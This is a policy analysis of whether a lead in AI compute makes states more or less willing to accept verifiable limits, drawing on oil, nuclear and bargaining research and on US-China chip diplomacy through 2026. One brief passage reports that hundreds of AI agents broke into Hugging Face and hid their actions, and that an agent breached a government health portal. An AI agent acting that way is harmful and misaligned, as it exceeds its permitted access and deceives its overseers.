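A few countries joined trade agreements they had stayed out of when their oil income fell, or when they thought it would. Oil dropped from 80% of Mexico's exports to 10% between 1985 and 1999, and in those years Mexico joined the main world and North American trade agreements. Venezuela joined the Andean Common Market in 1973, partly because it wrongly believed that its oil would soon run out. Acheson's consultants made a similar argument in 1946, when they said the United States should trade away an atomic monopoly it was going to lose. But Mexico also badly needed revenue, and Venezuela joined only after the other members had agreed to protect its industries.

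The main threat to the inference is reverse causation. A government that treats foreign investors badly may drive away other industries, leaving oil as a larger share of its exports. Ross and Voeten get similar results with oil production per person, which is less open to this problem. A bigger difficulty for AI is that they do not study limits on weapons or inspections of military sites. A country's attitude to trade tribunals may not predict whether it would sign an arms treaty.

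### Oil income and conflict

Oil may also affect how a state behaves outside any treaty. *Oil and Revolutionary Governments* (Colgan, 2010) uses data on 170 countries from 1945 to 2001. A country counts as a petrostate in years when its net oil exports are worth at least 10% of its economy. The outcome is the number of militarised disputes each country starts, from threats of force to full-scale wars.

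Petrostates started 94% more disputes per year than other states. Almost all of the difference came from revolutionary governments, whose leaders had taken power by force or mass uprising and then remade the country's institutions. Colgan estimates the following rates for a state that is average in other respects, such as population and income.

| Disputes started per year | Other governments | Revolutionary governments |
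|---|---|---|
| Not a petrostate | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| Petrostate | 0.09 | 0.39 |

In states without a revolutionary government, oil seems to make no difference to conflict or to reduce it slightly. Colgan argues that oil income helps an aggressive leader take risks, by paying for weapons and buying off domestic opponents, but also gives a cautious leader profitable trade to protect. If the same is true of compute, the size of a state's advantage would be a poor guide to its conduct unless one also knew what its government wanted.

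Only 31 countries were petrostates at any time in the sample, and the top figure in the table is based on 125 country-years, many of them in the Middle East. The result still holds when Colgan leaves out any one important country. However, relations with Washington may explain some of the difference that Colgan attributes to revolutions. Hagerdal (2021) points out that three conflict-prone oil producers were among the most frequent targets of American military intervention over the past half-century, while Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates were firm American allies.

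A state that starts few disputes may still resist limits. Saudi Arabia, one of the restrained producers, held out for more than a decade against American conditions on its nuclear programme.

### Why oil is a poor guide to compute

Oil may be unusual even among natural resources. Colgan repeated the analysis with minerals such as copper, gold and phosphate and found no evidence of the same effect, although only seven country-years combined a revolutionary government with a large mineral income. Colgan suggests that one reason is that states own most of the oil industry, so leaders can spend its income as they like.

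American chips and data centres belong mostly to private companies. The government collects taxes and an occasional fee, such as its cut of some chip sales to China, but a president can't use Nvidia's profits to buy weapons or reward supporters. If compute makes the United States less willing to accept a limit, the pressure is more likely to come from companies lobbying against it, and oil data provide little evidence about such lobbying.

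Chips also age quickly. Oil left in the ground is still there when a treaty ends, but an idle chip loses value every month. If a state with 72% of the world's compute stopped adding chips while the world total kept doubling every nine months, its share would fall to 18% after 18 months. The leader would therefore lose a lot by pausing alone. Its advantage also lasts only as long as it keeps investing, so a government that doubted its companies could sustain that investment might be more willing to bargain, as Venezuela was.

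Oil exporters have oil in their own territory, but the United States depends on other countries for much of the chip supply chain. It therefore can't ignore its partners as some oil exporters ignored theirs, which gives it a reason to cooperate with its suppliers, though not necessarily with China.

Oil and chips also differ in their economic effects. In Ross and Voeten's data, oil income below about $100 per person has no effect on cooperation. Larger oil exports push up wages and the exchange rate, which makes a country's other goods too expensive to sell abroad. Its government then has less use for trade agreements. Chip sales have not done this to the United States, which still exports a wide range of goods and services. Ross and Voeten find that countries with more non-oil exports tend to make more commitments, so the United States may resemble those countries more than it resembles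 Venezuela.

One part of the oil argument carries over to compute. A seller whose customers have no good substitute can get what it wants without binding itself in return. Nvidia is in that position today, and perhaps Washington is too, but that would change if Huawei's chips caught up.

### Nuclear help and later weapons programmes

Research on nuclear programmes covers states that receive an input they lack from others. Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, analysed more than 2,000 agreements from 1950 to 2000 under which one country gave another civilian nuclear assistance. Countries that received assistance were more likely both to start a weapons programme and to complete a bomb, especially if they faced military threats. This was true even of help suppliers tended to think harmless, such as training scientists or building power reactors.

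This evidence is weaker because countries did not receive the help at random. A government that secretly wanted a bomb had good reason to ask for reactors and training, so the agreements might be a sign of its plans rather than their cause. In his doctoral thesis, *The Nuclear Marketplace and Grand Strategy*, Fuhrmann checked whether suppliers favoured oil producers and found no significant support for the idea. Checking whether a government secretly wanted weapons is much harder.

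Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, looks only at nuclear power and finds a weaker link. Of the 17 countries that sought nuclear weapons between 1954 and 2009, five had begun building power reactors first, and only Argentina already had one running. Another 28 countries had power reactors or had started building them, but never sought a bomb. By these counts, 15% of the countries that started with nuclear energy later pursued weapons. Leaving out the seven of the 28 that inherited their reactors when larger countries broke up would raise the share only to 19%.

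Miller reports that countries with nuclear energy were not significantly more likely to begin or finish a weapons programme. Miller suggests that an energy programme makes weapons easier to build but also attracts inspectors and spies, and gives foreign governments something to cut off. Thirty-one countries had working nuclear energy programmes at the time of the study, and only 12 made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor.

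States that wanted to avoid this pressure could work in secret, as Israel, North Korea and Iraq did. In 1983 the CIA found no identifiable weapons programme in Iraq and judged that the country's chances of getting a bomb in the 1990s depended critically on a foreign reactor. Iraq instead developed uranium enrichment, largely unnoticed.

### Dependence and the threat of sanctions

Miller (2014), *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, provides the strongest evidence that dependence can produce restraint. It combines a worldwide sample from 1950 to 2000 with a new list of American sanctions against states seeking nuclear weapons. After Congress made the threat of such sanctions credible in the late 1970s, states that depended on the United States for trade or security were less likely to start weapons programmes. But sanctions failed to stop most programmes already running.

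These two findings fit together because of a selection effect. Suppose that 20 governments consider building a bomb, and that 12 of them depend on the United States. A credible threat of sanctions deters ten of the 12. The other ten governments go ahead, and sanctions stop one of them. Counting only the sanctions imposed would give a success rate of 10%, although the threat had prevented ten programmes.

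Nearly a dozen countries began nuclear weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple did so afterwards, according to *Nicholas Miller*, Brown University's profile of the researcher. Miller's thesis, *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation*, attributes most of this decline to the deterrent effect of sanctions.

That may overstate the effect of sanctions, because much else changed in the same years. In a roundtable published by ISSF, a forum for security scholars, two reviewers argued that Miller pays too little attention to the supply side, including the Nuclear Suppliers Group. A third pointed to the Soviet Union's role. Dependence is also hard to interpret, because a country that relied on American troops had both more to lose from sanctions and less need for its own bomb.

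The leverage may also be shrinking. Miller (2019) already proposed steps to keep sanctions "a viable tool", and Bell and Tretter (2023) expected the United States to have to "pay more" for nonproliferation deals. The generous terms it offered Saudi Arabia in 2026 fit that prediction.

### Whether the nuclear findings conflict

Fuhrmann's 2009 article and Miller's 2014 article seem to disagree, since Fuhrmann finds that help from abroad encourages weapons programmes and Miller finds that dependence discourages them. Both study the decision to start a programme, but they examine different causes. Fuhrmann counts assistance from any supplier, much of which a country keeps even if relations worsen. Miller measures how much a country would lose if one particular partner turned against it. Both causes were present in South Korea, where foreign help made a bomb easier to build but reliance on American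 troops and trade made it dangerous to try.

The period also matters, because Miller's effect appears only after the American threat became credible, and Fuhrmann's sample includes more than two decades before that. The two do disagree about power reactors. Fuhrmann counts them as a risk, while Miller's 2017 article concludes that they largely are not.

This suggests that dependence on others for chips restrains a state most before it has an alternative. China is already building its own chip industry, much as the states that sanctions failed to stop were already building bombs. A threat to cut off supply might persuade a smaller country never to begin. It would probably do less to make China stop, but it could be one of several reasons for China to accept a limit.

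The comparison is incomplete because the nuclear studies cover only whether a state gave up a weapon that its supplier already had. In most cases the supplier gave up very little, whereas an AI agreement would have to bind the state with the chips as well.

### Bargaining experiments

In a laboratory, researchers can decide who has power and when it will shift, which avoids the problem of hidden causes. In *The Dark Side of the Future* (Tingley 2011), paid participants divided resources while their bargaining strength changed. The more likely the game was to continue, the more often the outcome was wasteful. This is the opposite of the usual finding that people cooperate better when they expect to meet again.

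A hypothetical example shows why. Two players divide 100 in each round. One of them can start a fight, which destroys a fifth of the money in that round and every later round and gives the winner the rest. That player has a 70% chance of winning a fight now but only a 30% chance from the next round on. The other player can offer all of this round's money to avoid a fight, but in later rounds will offer no more than the first player could then win on average by fighting, which is 24 a round.

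| Chance of another round each time | Value of fighting now | Most that the rival can credibly offer |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 112 | 124 |
| 80% | 280 | 196 |

One generous payment is enough to keep the peace when the game is likely to be short, but in a longer game the player about to weaken cares more about the later rounds, and nothing its rival can promise makes up for what it would lose in them. A leader that expected a rival to overtake it would face the same choice, and a single concession from the follower would be worth less the longer the leader expected the competition to matter.

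*Rationalist Experiments on War* (Quek, 2017) compared the two main explanations for failed bargains, the commitment problem and private information. In the laboratory, a coming shift in power sharply increased conflict. When power was shifting, adding private information made no significant difference. If governments behaved this way, a promise about who would be ahead later might matter more to an AI deal than better intelligence about who is ahead now.

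The experiments are good evidence that the mechanism works on people, but weaker evidence of how strong it is among states. The stakes were small, and no player had to answer to a parliament or an army. The rules also fixed the shift in power in advance, whereas states negotiating over compute could agree to slow it, for instance by freezing the number of chips. Neither experiment included inspectors, so they don't show whether inspections would have made the players more willing to settle.

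### Games about AI races

Several groups have run exercises in which players act as governments or companies developing AI. In the longest-running, *Intelligence Rising*, players choose research and policies over several simulated years of AI progress, and facilitators decide the results. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on facilitators' experience of 43 games over four years. Players often raced, and the races tended to be destabilising. Players also repeatedly reached international agreements, but many of these were hard to maintain. Unexpected crises could change the course of a game.

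These are impressions from the people who ran the games. Gruetzemacher and colleagues did not record how often the players with the most compute accepted limits, or whether they did so less often than players who were behind. The games were also meant to teach participants about AI risk, which may have made agreements more likely than they would be among real officials.

Later exercises by the AI Futures Project and RAND leave the same gap, and neither group published a count of how often players with a compute lead accepted limits. The AI Futures Project ran about 25 tabletop exercises while preparing *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, but used them to develop the story, not to test an effect. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercises, also from 2025, participants played senior American officials responding to a sudden AI crisis. Because there was no rival team, the exercises could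 show how a leader might react to danger but not whether that leader would sign a limit with a rival.

No study in this section measures how a state's willingness to accept verifiable limits on AI changes with its share of compute. The oil studies cover real governments and treaties, but they concern oil rather than compute. The nuclear studies involve a strategic input but look mainly at the buyer. The laboratory experiments control who is stronger but leave out inspection. The AI games include most of the relevant elements, but nobody varied the compute shares systematically.

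In a better game, organisers would randomly assign the leading team 55% or 85% of the compute in each game and keep the gap between the models the same. Both teams would respond to the same offers, such as a cap with inspections or a cap without them, before negotiating freely. With 43 games split evenly between the two conditions, the organisers could reliably detect only a very large effect, such as a fall in acceptance from 70% to 30%. Detecting a fall from 50% to 30% would take about 90 games in each condition. The organisers would also need players who think like officials, since students or AI researchers might value a lead differently than defence officials would.

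## What the United States and China have done since 2022

Neither the United States nor China has publicly made the other an offer of that kind. Since October 2022, the US government has withheld some AI chips from China, let it buy some and bargained over others. In return, it asked for money, minerals and purchases of farm goods. It did not ask China to limit its AI development in any of the published terms.

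### Withholding chips, 2022 to early 2025

The US rules of 7 October 2022 required a licence to send China any chip that exceeded thresholds for both processing power and the speed of its connections to other chips. They also restricted the machines that make advanced chips. Nvidia slowed the connections on its existing chips to below the threshold and legally sold them to Chinese buyers for about a year. In October 2023 the Commerce Department dropped the connection test and tightened the limits on processing. Nvidia then designed the H20, which has about 15% of the H100's processing power but faster memory. This made it weak for training but fairly good for inference, which means running a finished model.

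In December 2024 the United States added high-bandwidth memory to its export controls. The next day China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers use in chips, infrared optics and ammunition.

Three weeks before the first rules, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said that the United States needed as large a lead as possible in certain basic technologies, including advanced computing. The controls followed from that aim, and China could not get them eased by accepting limits or inspections. The Cairo Review traces the controls partly to researchers who wanted to keep anyone from misusing AI, and argues that their idea turned into a policy of slowing China down.

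The AI Diffusion Framework of January 2025 offered chips in return for conditions, though not to China. It would have let close allies buy freely and capped sales to most other countries, with companies able to raise the caps by meeting security standards. These standards were meant to stop buyers from passing chips to China and to protect models from theft, but they did not limit what buyers could train. The Trump administration cancelled the framework in May 2025, two days before it would have taken effect.

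### Selling chips, 2025 and 2026

In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped sales of the H20 too, and Nvidia expected to lose up to $5.5 billion as a result. According to the Cairo Review, supporters of the controls saw inference as the last stage at which a shortage of hardware could hold China back, because systems that reason at length or act on a user's behalf need so much hardware to run. The same month, China responded to new American tariffs by requiring export licences for seven rare earths, metals used in magnets for cars and missiles.

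In July Washington let the sales resume. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, said the decision was part of an agreement about rare-earth magnets. In August Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to pay the government 15% of their revenue from these chips in return for being allowed to sell them. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the money would help pay down the national debt and that other industries might adopt the same model, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia, AMD China revenue deal could be model for others, says Bessent* (2025).

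Chinese officials urged companies to avoid the H20, and the internet regulator raised its complaint about hidden controls in the chip. Bessent took the officials' advice as a sign that Beijing feared Nvidia's chips would become the standard in China.

In October 2025 China announced much wider controls on rare earths, and Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff on all Chinese goods, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bessent and Greer play 'good cop, bad cop' with China trade war* (2025). The Edge Singapore reported that Bessent suggested Washington might extend its tariff truce for longer than the usual three months if China dropped the plan. The two presidents reached a deal in South Korea at the end of the month. The Chinese commitments listed in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) include effectively eliminating the controls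 on rare earths and other critical minerals, ending retaliation against American chip companies, and stopping the flow of ingredients for fentanyl. In exchange, the United States lowered some tariffs and suspended for a year a new rule that had extended its export restrictions to companies at least half-owned by firms on its lists.

The phrase "effectively eliminating" turned out to be too strong. After the presidents met in Beijing in May 2026, the White House wrote only that China would address American concerns about shortages of yttrium, scandium, neodymium and indium. Financial News (2026) notes that there was no specific agreement on the subject. In November, the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, was still raising rare earths in calls with Beijing.

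In December 2025, Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the revenue. The H200 has more than six times the processing power of the H20, which his administration had banned eight months earlier. Because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, the government collects its share as a tariff when the chips pass through the United States on their way from Taiwan to China.

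The rules for these sales, published in January 2026, set several conditions that officials could check. Nvidia could send China at most half the volume it sold to American customers. An independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, and buyers had to show they had adequate security and would not use the chips for military purposes. But the rules did not limit the size of the models that Chinese buyers could train with the chips.

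The Chinese government again discouraged purchases. Reuters reported in January that customs officers had orders not to let the H200 in and that officials had told companies to buy it only when necessary. Later that month the government reportedly approved purchases by several large technology companies. Its caution is a problem for any plan to offer China chips in exchange for limits on AI. China hesitated over chips that came with few conditions, and it would presumably value them less if they came with foreign inspectors. But Chinese companies clearly want the chips, since smugglers have found so many buyers. The government may also have been trying to get better terms, or to protect Huawei's sales until Huawei's chips improve.

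The latest American step, however, tightened export controls. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department announced that companies headquartered outside the United States would need a licence to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil. The aim was to stop Chinese companies from using American chips in foreign data centres, as ByteDance does in Malaysia. According to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, the rule took effect the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. The five countries depend on others for their chips and can now get them most easily by hosting American-owned data centres, which gives Washington more control over how anyone uses the chips.

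| Date | American decision | What the United States sought in return | Limit on Chinese AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 to December 2024 | Restricted chips, chipmaking machines and memory | Nothing, since the aim was a lead | None |
| July and August 2025 | Resumed H20 sales | Rare-earth magnets and 15% of revenue | None |
| November 2025 | Suspended the ownership rule and cut tariffs | Minerals, farm purchases and action on fentanyl | None |
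| December 2025 and January 2026 | Allowed some H200 sales | 25% of sales | No military use by buyers |
| November 2026 | Restricted chips in five other countries | Nothing | None |

The two governments may have discussed other terms in private. What they published suggests that the United States is willing to part with chips, but has had more urgent uses for them than AI safety. Every time Washington relaxes an export control to get magnets, it has one fewer to relax in return for inspections, and China can demand further concessions by restricting another mineral. In remarks quoted in NDTV Profit's *Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI*, Victor Gao of the Centre for China and Globalization said that China's hold on rare earths would stop the United States from using AI for evil. Gao does not speak for the Chinese government, but the 2025 deals show that the minerals give China some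 protection against pressure over chips.

Divisions in Washington also make a trade harder. Bessent told Congress it was very important to keep advanced chips away from other countries, according to Yeni Safak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*. In November 2026 he complained that Lutnick's department was too slow to restrict certain Nvidia chips. That same month, Trump put off tougher limits to avoid insulting China before his visit. He also suggested that Nvidia might sell its Blackwell chips there in two or three years, once they are no longer the best. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that China will eventually get the chips without conceding anything on AI.

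### Access to models

American companies began to block Chinese users from their models before the US government did. OpenAI blocked access from China in 2024, and in September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies that are more than half Chinese-owned. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) cites reports that customers in China could still reach OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud service and used them to train their own models.

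In September 2026, American security agencies alleged distillation on a much larger scale. They accused Alibaba, DeepSeek and others of extracting billions of tokens (the small units of text that models process) since at least late 2024, and said the Chinese government may have known, according to The Straits Times' *US' Bessent warns 'nothing would matter' if China wins the AI race*.

The government's own restrictions on models have been brief. The Diffusion Framework, which never took effect, would have required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. In June 2026 the Commerce Department went further and briefly cut off foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's strongest models. Dodge and Hochberg describe a letter that told Anthropic to treat its newest models as export-controlled but left unclear whether this covered the use of the models,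 the models themselves, or both. Anthropic responded by withdrawing Mythos and Fable from public release.

The reported reason was that researchers at Amazon had shown how users could get around the models' safeguards. Dodge and Hochberg object that no frontier model could pass such a test. If the reported reason is right, the suspension was a response to misuse and had little to do with bargaining. It involved no demand on China, whose companies Anthropic had already excluded, and it affected customers in allied countries as much as anyone else. Like buyers of American reactor fuel in 1974, though on a smaller scale, those customers learned that a supplier could cut them off overnight even when it had no dispute with them.

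### Whether a lead makes it easier to slow down

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes the main argument that control of chips helps restraint. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay of 12 September 2026, he called on developers to slow the growth of AI capabilities. He argued that chip controls make this possible by preserving a lead, so American companies could slow down without China overtaking them. The reasoning is the same in Gan's model, where a leader can pause alone for about as long as its lead lasts.

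Amodei warned in 2017 that a race between the United States and China could lead to safety catastrophes, according to the Cairo Review, which presents his support for controls as a reversal. He could answer that the race is now under way regardless of his views, and that a wider lead makes it less tense. But that argument works only if whoever is ahead is willing to give up some of that lead. OpenAI's Sam Altman endorsed Amodei's position. Trump rejected it the next day, according to Yeni Safak's *Trump rejects AI slowdown, says 'whoever wins AI wins'*.

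Trump has openly linked the US lead in AI to his refusal to accept limits. After the September summit, he told reporters that people who wanted to put the brakes on AI were trying to stop American progress because the country was far ahead of China. Asked about working with China on AI, he replied, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," according to Al Jazeera's *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). At the United Nations, he rejected what he called a globalist scheme to control AI.

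Bessent has given a different reason, that the United States can't pause because China won't. Verification could in principle answer this objection, since inspectors might show that China had paused. It could not answer Trump's, because he wants to keep the lead whatever China does. In the RAND model's terms, Bessent describes a coordination game, while Trump describes a race that he would rather win than stop. These may not be their real reasons, though. Bessent was also trying to persuade Americans to accept data centres near their homes, and praising a pause would have weakened his case.

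So the American lead has probably made a slowdown safer without making the US government want one. A company with Amodei's views could still use the lead to slow down on its own, but it would lose ground to American competitors as well as Chinese ones.

### Whether controls harden the race

Critics of the controls think the pressure is part of the problem. An essay in the Cairo Review argues that American policy treats AI as a contest one country must win outright, which gives Beijing reason to see any American progress as a threat. Its warning about Taiwan follows from this, since American companies depend on Taiwanese chips. The essay adds that China's leading AI companies are civilian firms with few or no military links, so controls aimed at the Chinese military mostly hurt ordinary businesses. It also puts the cost to the world's chip companies at hundreds of billions of dollars.

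China's public reaction to the controls partly supports this. Asia Times (2026) reports a consensus among Chinese commentators that more curbs would only push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency. The commentators also pointed to the AI partnerships China formed in July 2026 with 28 countries, mainly in the Global South. But Beijing wanted its own chip industry long before 2022, so some of the move towards self-sufficiency would have happened anyway.

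The two governments agreed to a dialogue in 2026 with most of the controls still in force, and they met in Shenzhen within days of a new control. The Cairo Review's claim that the controls block progress on safety was therefore too strong. The controls may still have kept the agenda short, but nobody can tell how much further the talks would have gone without them, because the two countries also disagree about Taiwan, trade and Iran.

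### Why Beijing might want limits

Dodge and Hochberg accept that China wants international limits on AI and give two reasons. They think China intends to cheat, because American courts would enforce a treaty on American companies while the Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies ignored it. They also think China would gain if everyone else slowed down, because it is behind in models and hardware. They compare the cheating they expect with Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet violations of arms agreements, and recommend that the United States deny China chips, cloud access, software and talent for as long as it can.

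The two motives they describe would lead China to behave differently. A government that wants a limit because it is losing should accept inspections as long as they also cover the leader, while one that plans to cheat should refuse them or try to weaken them. An American offer of mutual inspections would help tell the two apart, but Washington has not made one. Dodge and Hochberg would call the offer pointless because they consider it almost impossible to verify what an AI system is doing. They say that computing time and electricity are not suited to inspections or ceilings. Yet they also want strict controls on chips that buyers already have, and enforcing those controls would require much the same counting and tracking as a treaty.

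Dodge and Hochberg cite estimates that the West's hold on key inputs will last another five to ten years, and they think good policy could extend it to around ten. Acheson's consultants wanted to trade away an advantage of similar length, but Dodge and Hochberg want the United States to use the time to get further ahead. The facts don't settle which approach is better, because that depends on a prediction about whether China would keep a bargain after the advantage was gone.

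Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, puts more weight on what China expects. In panel remarks quoted by VOA, he said that the United States is ahead but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks on cooperation. His view fits the historical cases, in which followers tended to refuse limits when they expected to gain ground, but it conflicts with Trump's belief that the United States leads by a lot. If both governments expect to come out ahead, the terms that one would accept may look worse to the other than continuing to race. Their public statements may exaggerate how much their expectations differ, because both have reason to sound confident.

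McGuire's argument could support either wider or narrower controls. If the gap grew until China lost hope of closing it, Beijing might find a limit more attractive, or it might take bigger risks, a concern raised in the Cairo Review.

Liu Chong, of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a research institute with ties to China's security ministry, has called for a minimum framework for managing risk, which is much less than a treaty on capabilities. Such a framework would suit a country that is behind in AI and fears accidents but doesn't want to freeze its position, and it would not require China to open its data centres. It might suit the leading country for the same reasons. Because the proposal is so modest, it only weakly supports Dodge and Hochberg's claim that China is eager for arms control, and it is one scholar's view rather than government policy.

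### What the two governments have agreed

Talks on AI began under President Biden. American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 but issued no joint statement. That November, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This is the closest the two countries have come to a shared limit on AI, but it includes no way to check compliance and requires neither side to give up anything it is known to want.

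After Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the Chinese foreign ministry announced that the two governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The White House fact sheet from the Washington summit in September, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), describes this as a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November. It also describes a channel for communicating about incidents. The Chinese foreign ministry described the same two measures but called the technology AI. Neither text mentions a cap, an inspection or a pause. Before the summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave the technology exactly where it was, and that China did too. Xi said the two countries had a duty to keep AI under human control, according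 to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

That summer, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and tried to hide what they had done. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached one of its government health portals. If agents from one country got into the other's power grid, the second country's government would have to decide quickly whether it was under attack, and the channel might help it do so.

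Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that the channel would need each government to make its own companies report serious incidents. He said the two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other, and assign technical staff to handle the messages. The published texts include none of these requirements. The investor Stephen Wu asks in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* whether a stolen model or a market crash would count as an incident, and who would answer on each side.

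On 10 November Bessent told the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations that Washington expected the two sides to use the dialogue to exchange good practice for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command. He also mentioned the direct channel for serious incidents and warned against illusions about the two countries' differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) notes that he did not say whether the channel was working yet.

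Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Xi called for closer coordination against the safety risks of AI, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in Global Times, a newspaper owned by the Communist Party. According to the Chinese account, there would be more cooperation on AI and drug control, and an action plan for stable relations, but the account did not mention chips. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* describes no major breakthrough and says that Beijing had threatened countermeasures over the new export rule.

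China's suspension of its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony was also due to expire later in November. The wider trade truce ran until 10 January 2027, and the presidents planned to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

These agreements add only notification and exchanges of views and methods. Under a notification agreement, a government tells its rival about an event after it happens, and the rival has to trust that it is told about every event. Exchanging test methods helps each side find dangers in its own models but doesn't oblige either side to hold a model back. The commitment problem and the transparency-security trade-off matter mainly for limits and inspections, so the 2026 agreements hardly test either theory. However, Triolo sees a mild version of the trade-off in the incident channel. He expects the channel's survival to depend on how well it protects sensitive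 information.

A lead in AI may make a state more willing to hold talks but less willing to accept limits. Kyle Chan, the Brookings researcher who testified on China's AI goals, thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more freedom to approve talks. Chan also considers an AI arms control treaty very unlikely for the foreseeable future. If he is right about Trump, the confidence that made it easier for the United States to start talks is also a reason for it to refuse a cap. The agreements are still useful, because staff who have handled an incident together would be better placed to negotiate a harder agreement after a serious accident.

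### Votes and signatures on military AI

Governments have also taken positions on military AI at the United Nations and at the REAIM summits on responsible military use of AI, which the Netherlands and South Korea started in 2023. In principle, one could compare these positions across many countries. The UN resolutions below concern autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without further human action.

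| Text | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| REAIM call to action, The Hague, February 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| UN resolution on autonomous weapons, December 2023 | For | Abstained |
| REAIM blueprint for action, Seoul, September 2024 | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| UN resolution on autonomous weapons, December 2025 | Against | Abstained |
| REAIM declaration, A Coruña, February 2026 | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

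More than 150 states voted for each of the two UN resolutions, and most of them have hardly any advanced chips. In A Coruña, 35 of the 85 countries present signed, including Britain, France, Germany, South Korea and Ukraine. The United States and China, which have the most compute, did not. At first glance, states seem to welcome limits when they lack compute and avoid them when they have a lot of it.

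This reading fits the details poorly. Russia has little advanced compute and voted against both UN resolutions. India voted against the first. Ukraine signed in A Coruña although it is fighting a war in which drones matter a great deal. China endorsed the text in The Hague but not the one in Seoul, though it was behind the United States in compute both times.

The United States went from supporting these texts to opposing them as its share of new compute rose, but its government also changed in January 2025. The Trump administration has been hostile to many kinds of international regulation, including rules unrelated to chips, and would probably have voted the same way with half as many data centres. Only two countries are far ahead of the rest in compute, and both are great powers with large armies, so there is no good way to separate the effect of compute from the effect of being such a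 power.

The texts also commit states to very little. They are not legally binding, and none provides for inspections or limits the training of models. A state that could not build an advanced autonomous weapon gives up nothing by voting to restrict it, much as many signatories of the Non-Proliferation Treaty renounced a bomb they had never wanted. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said in A Coruña that governments faced a prisoner's dilemma, because they wanted responsible rules but did not want to limit themselves while rivals moved ahead. That might explain why some stronger states refused even a weak text, but it might equally explain why Britain and France signed, since a text without inspections constrains its signatories very little.
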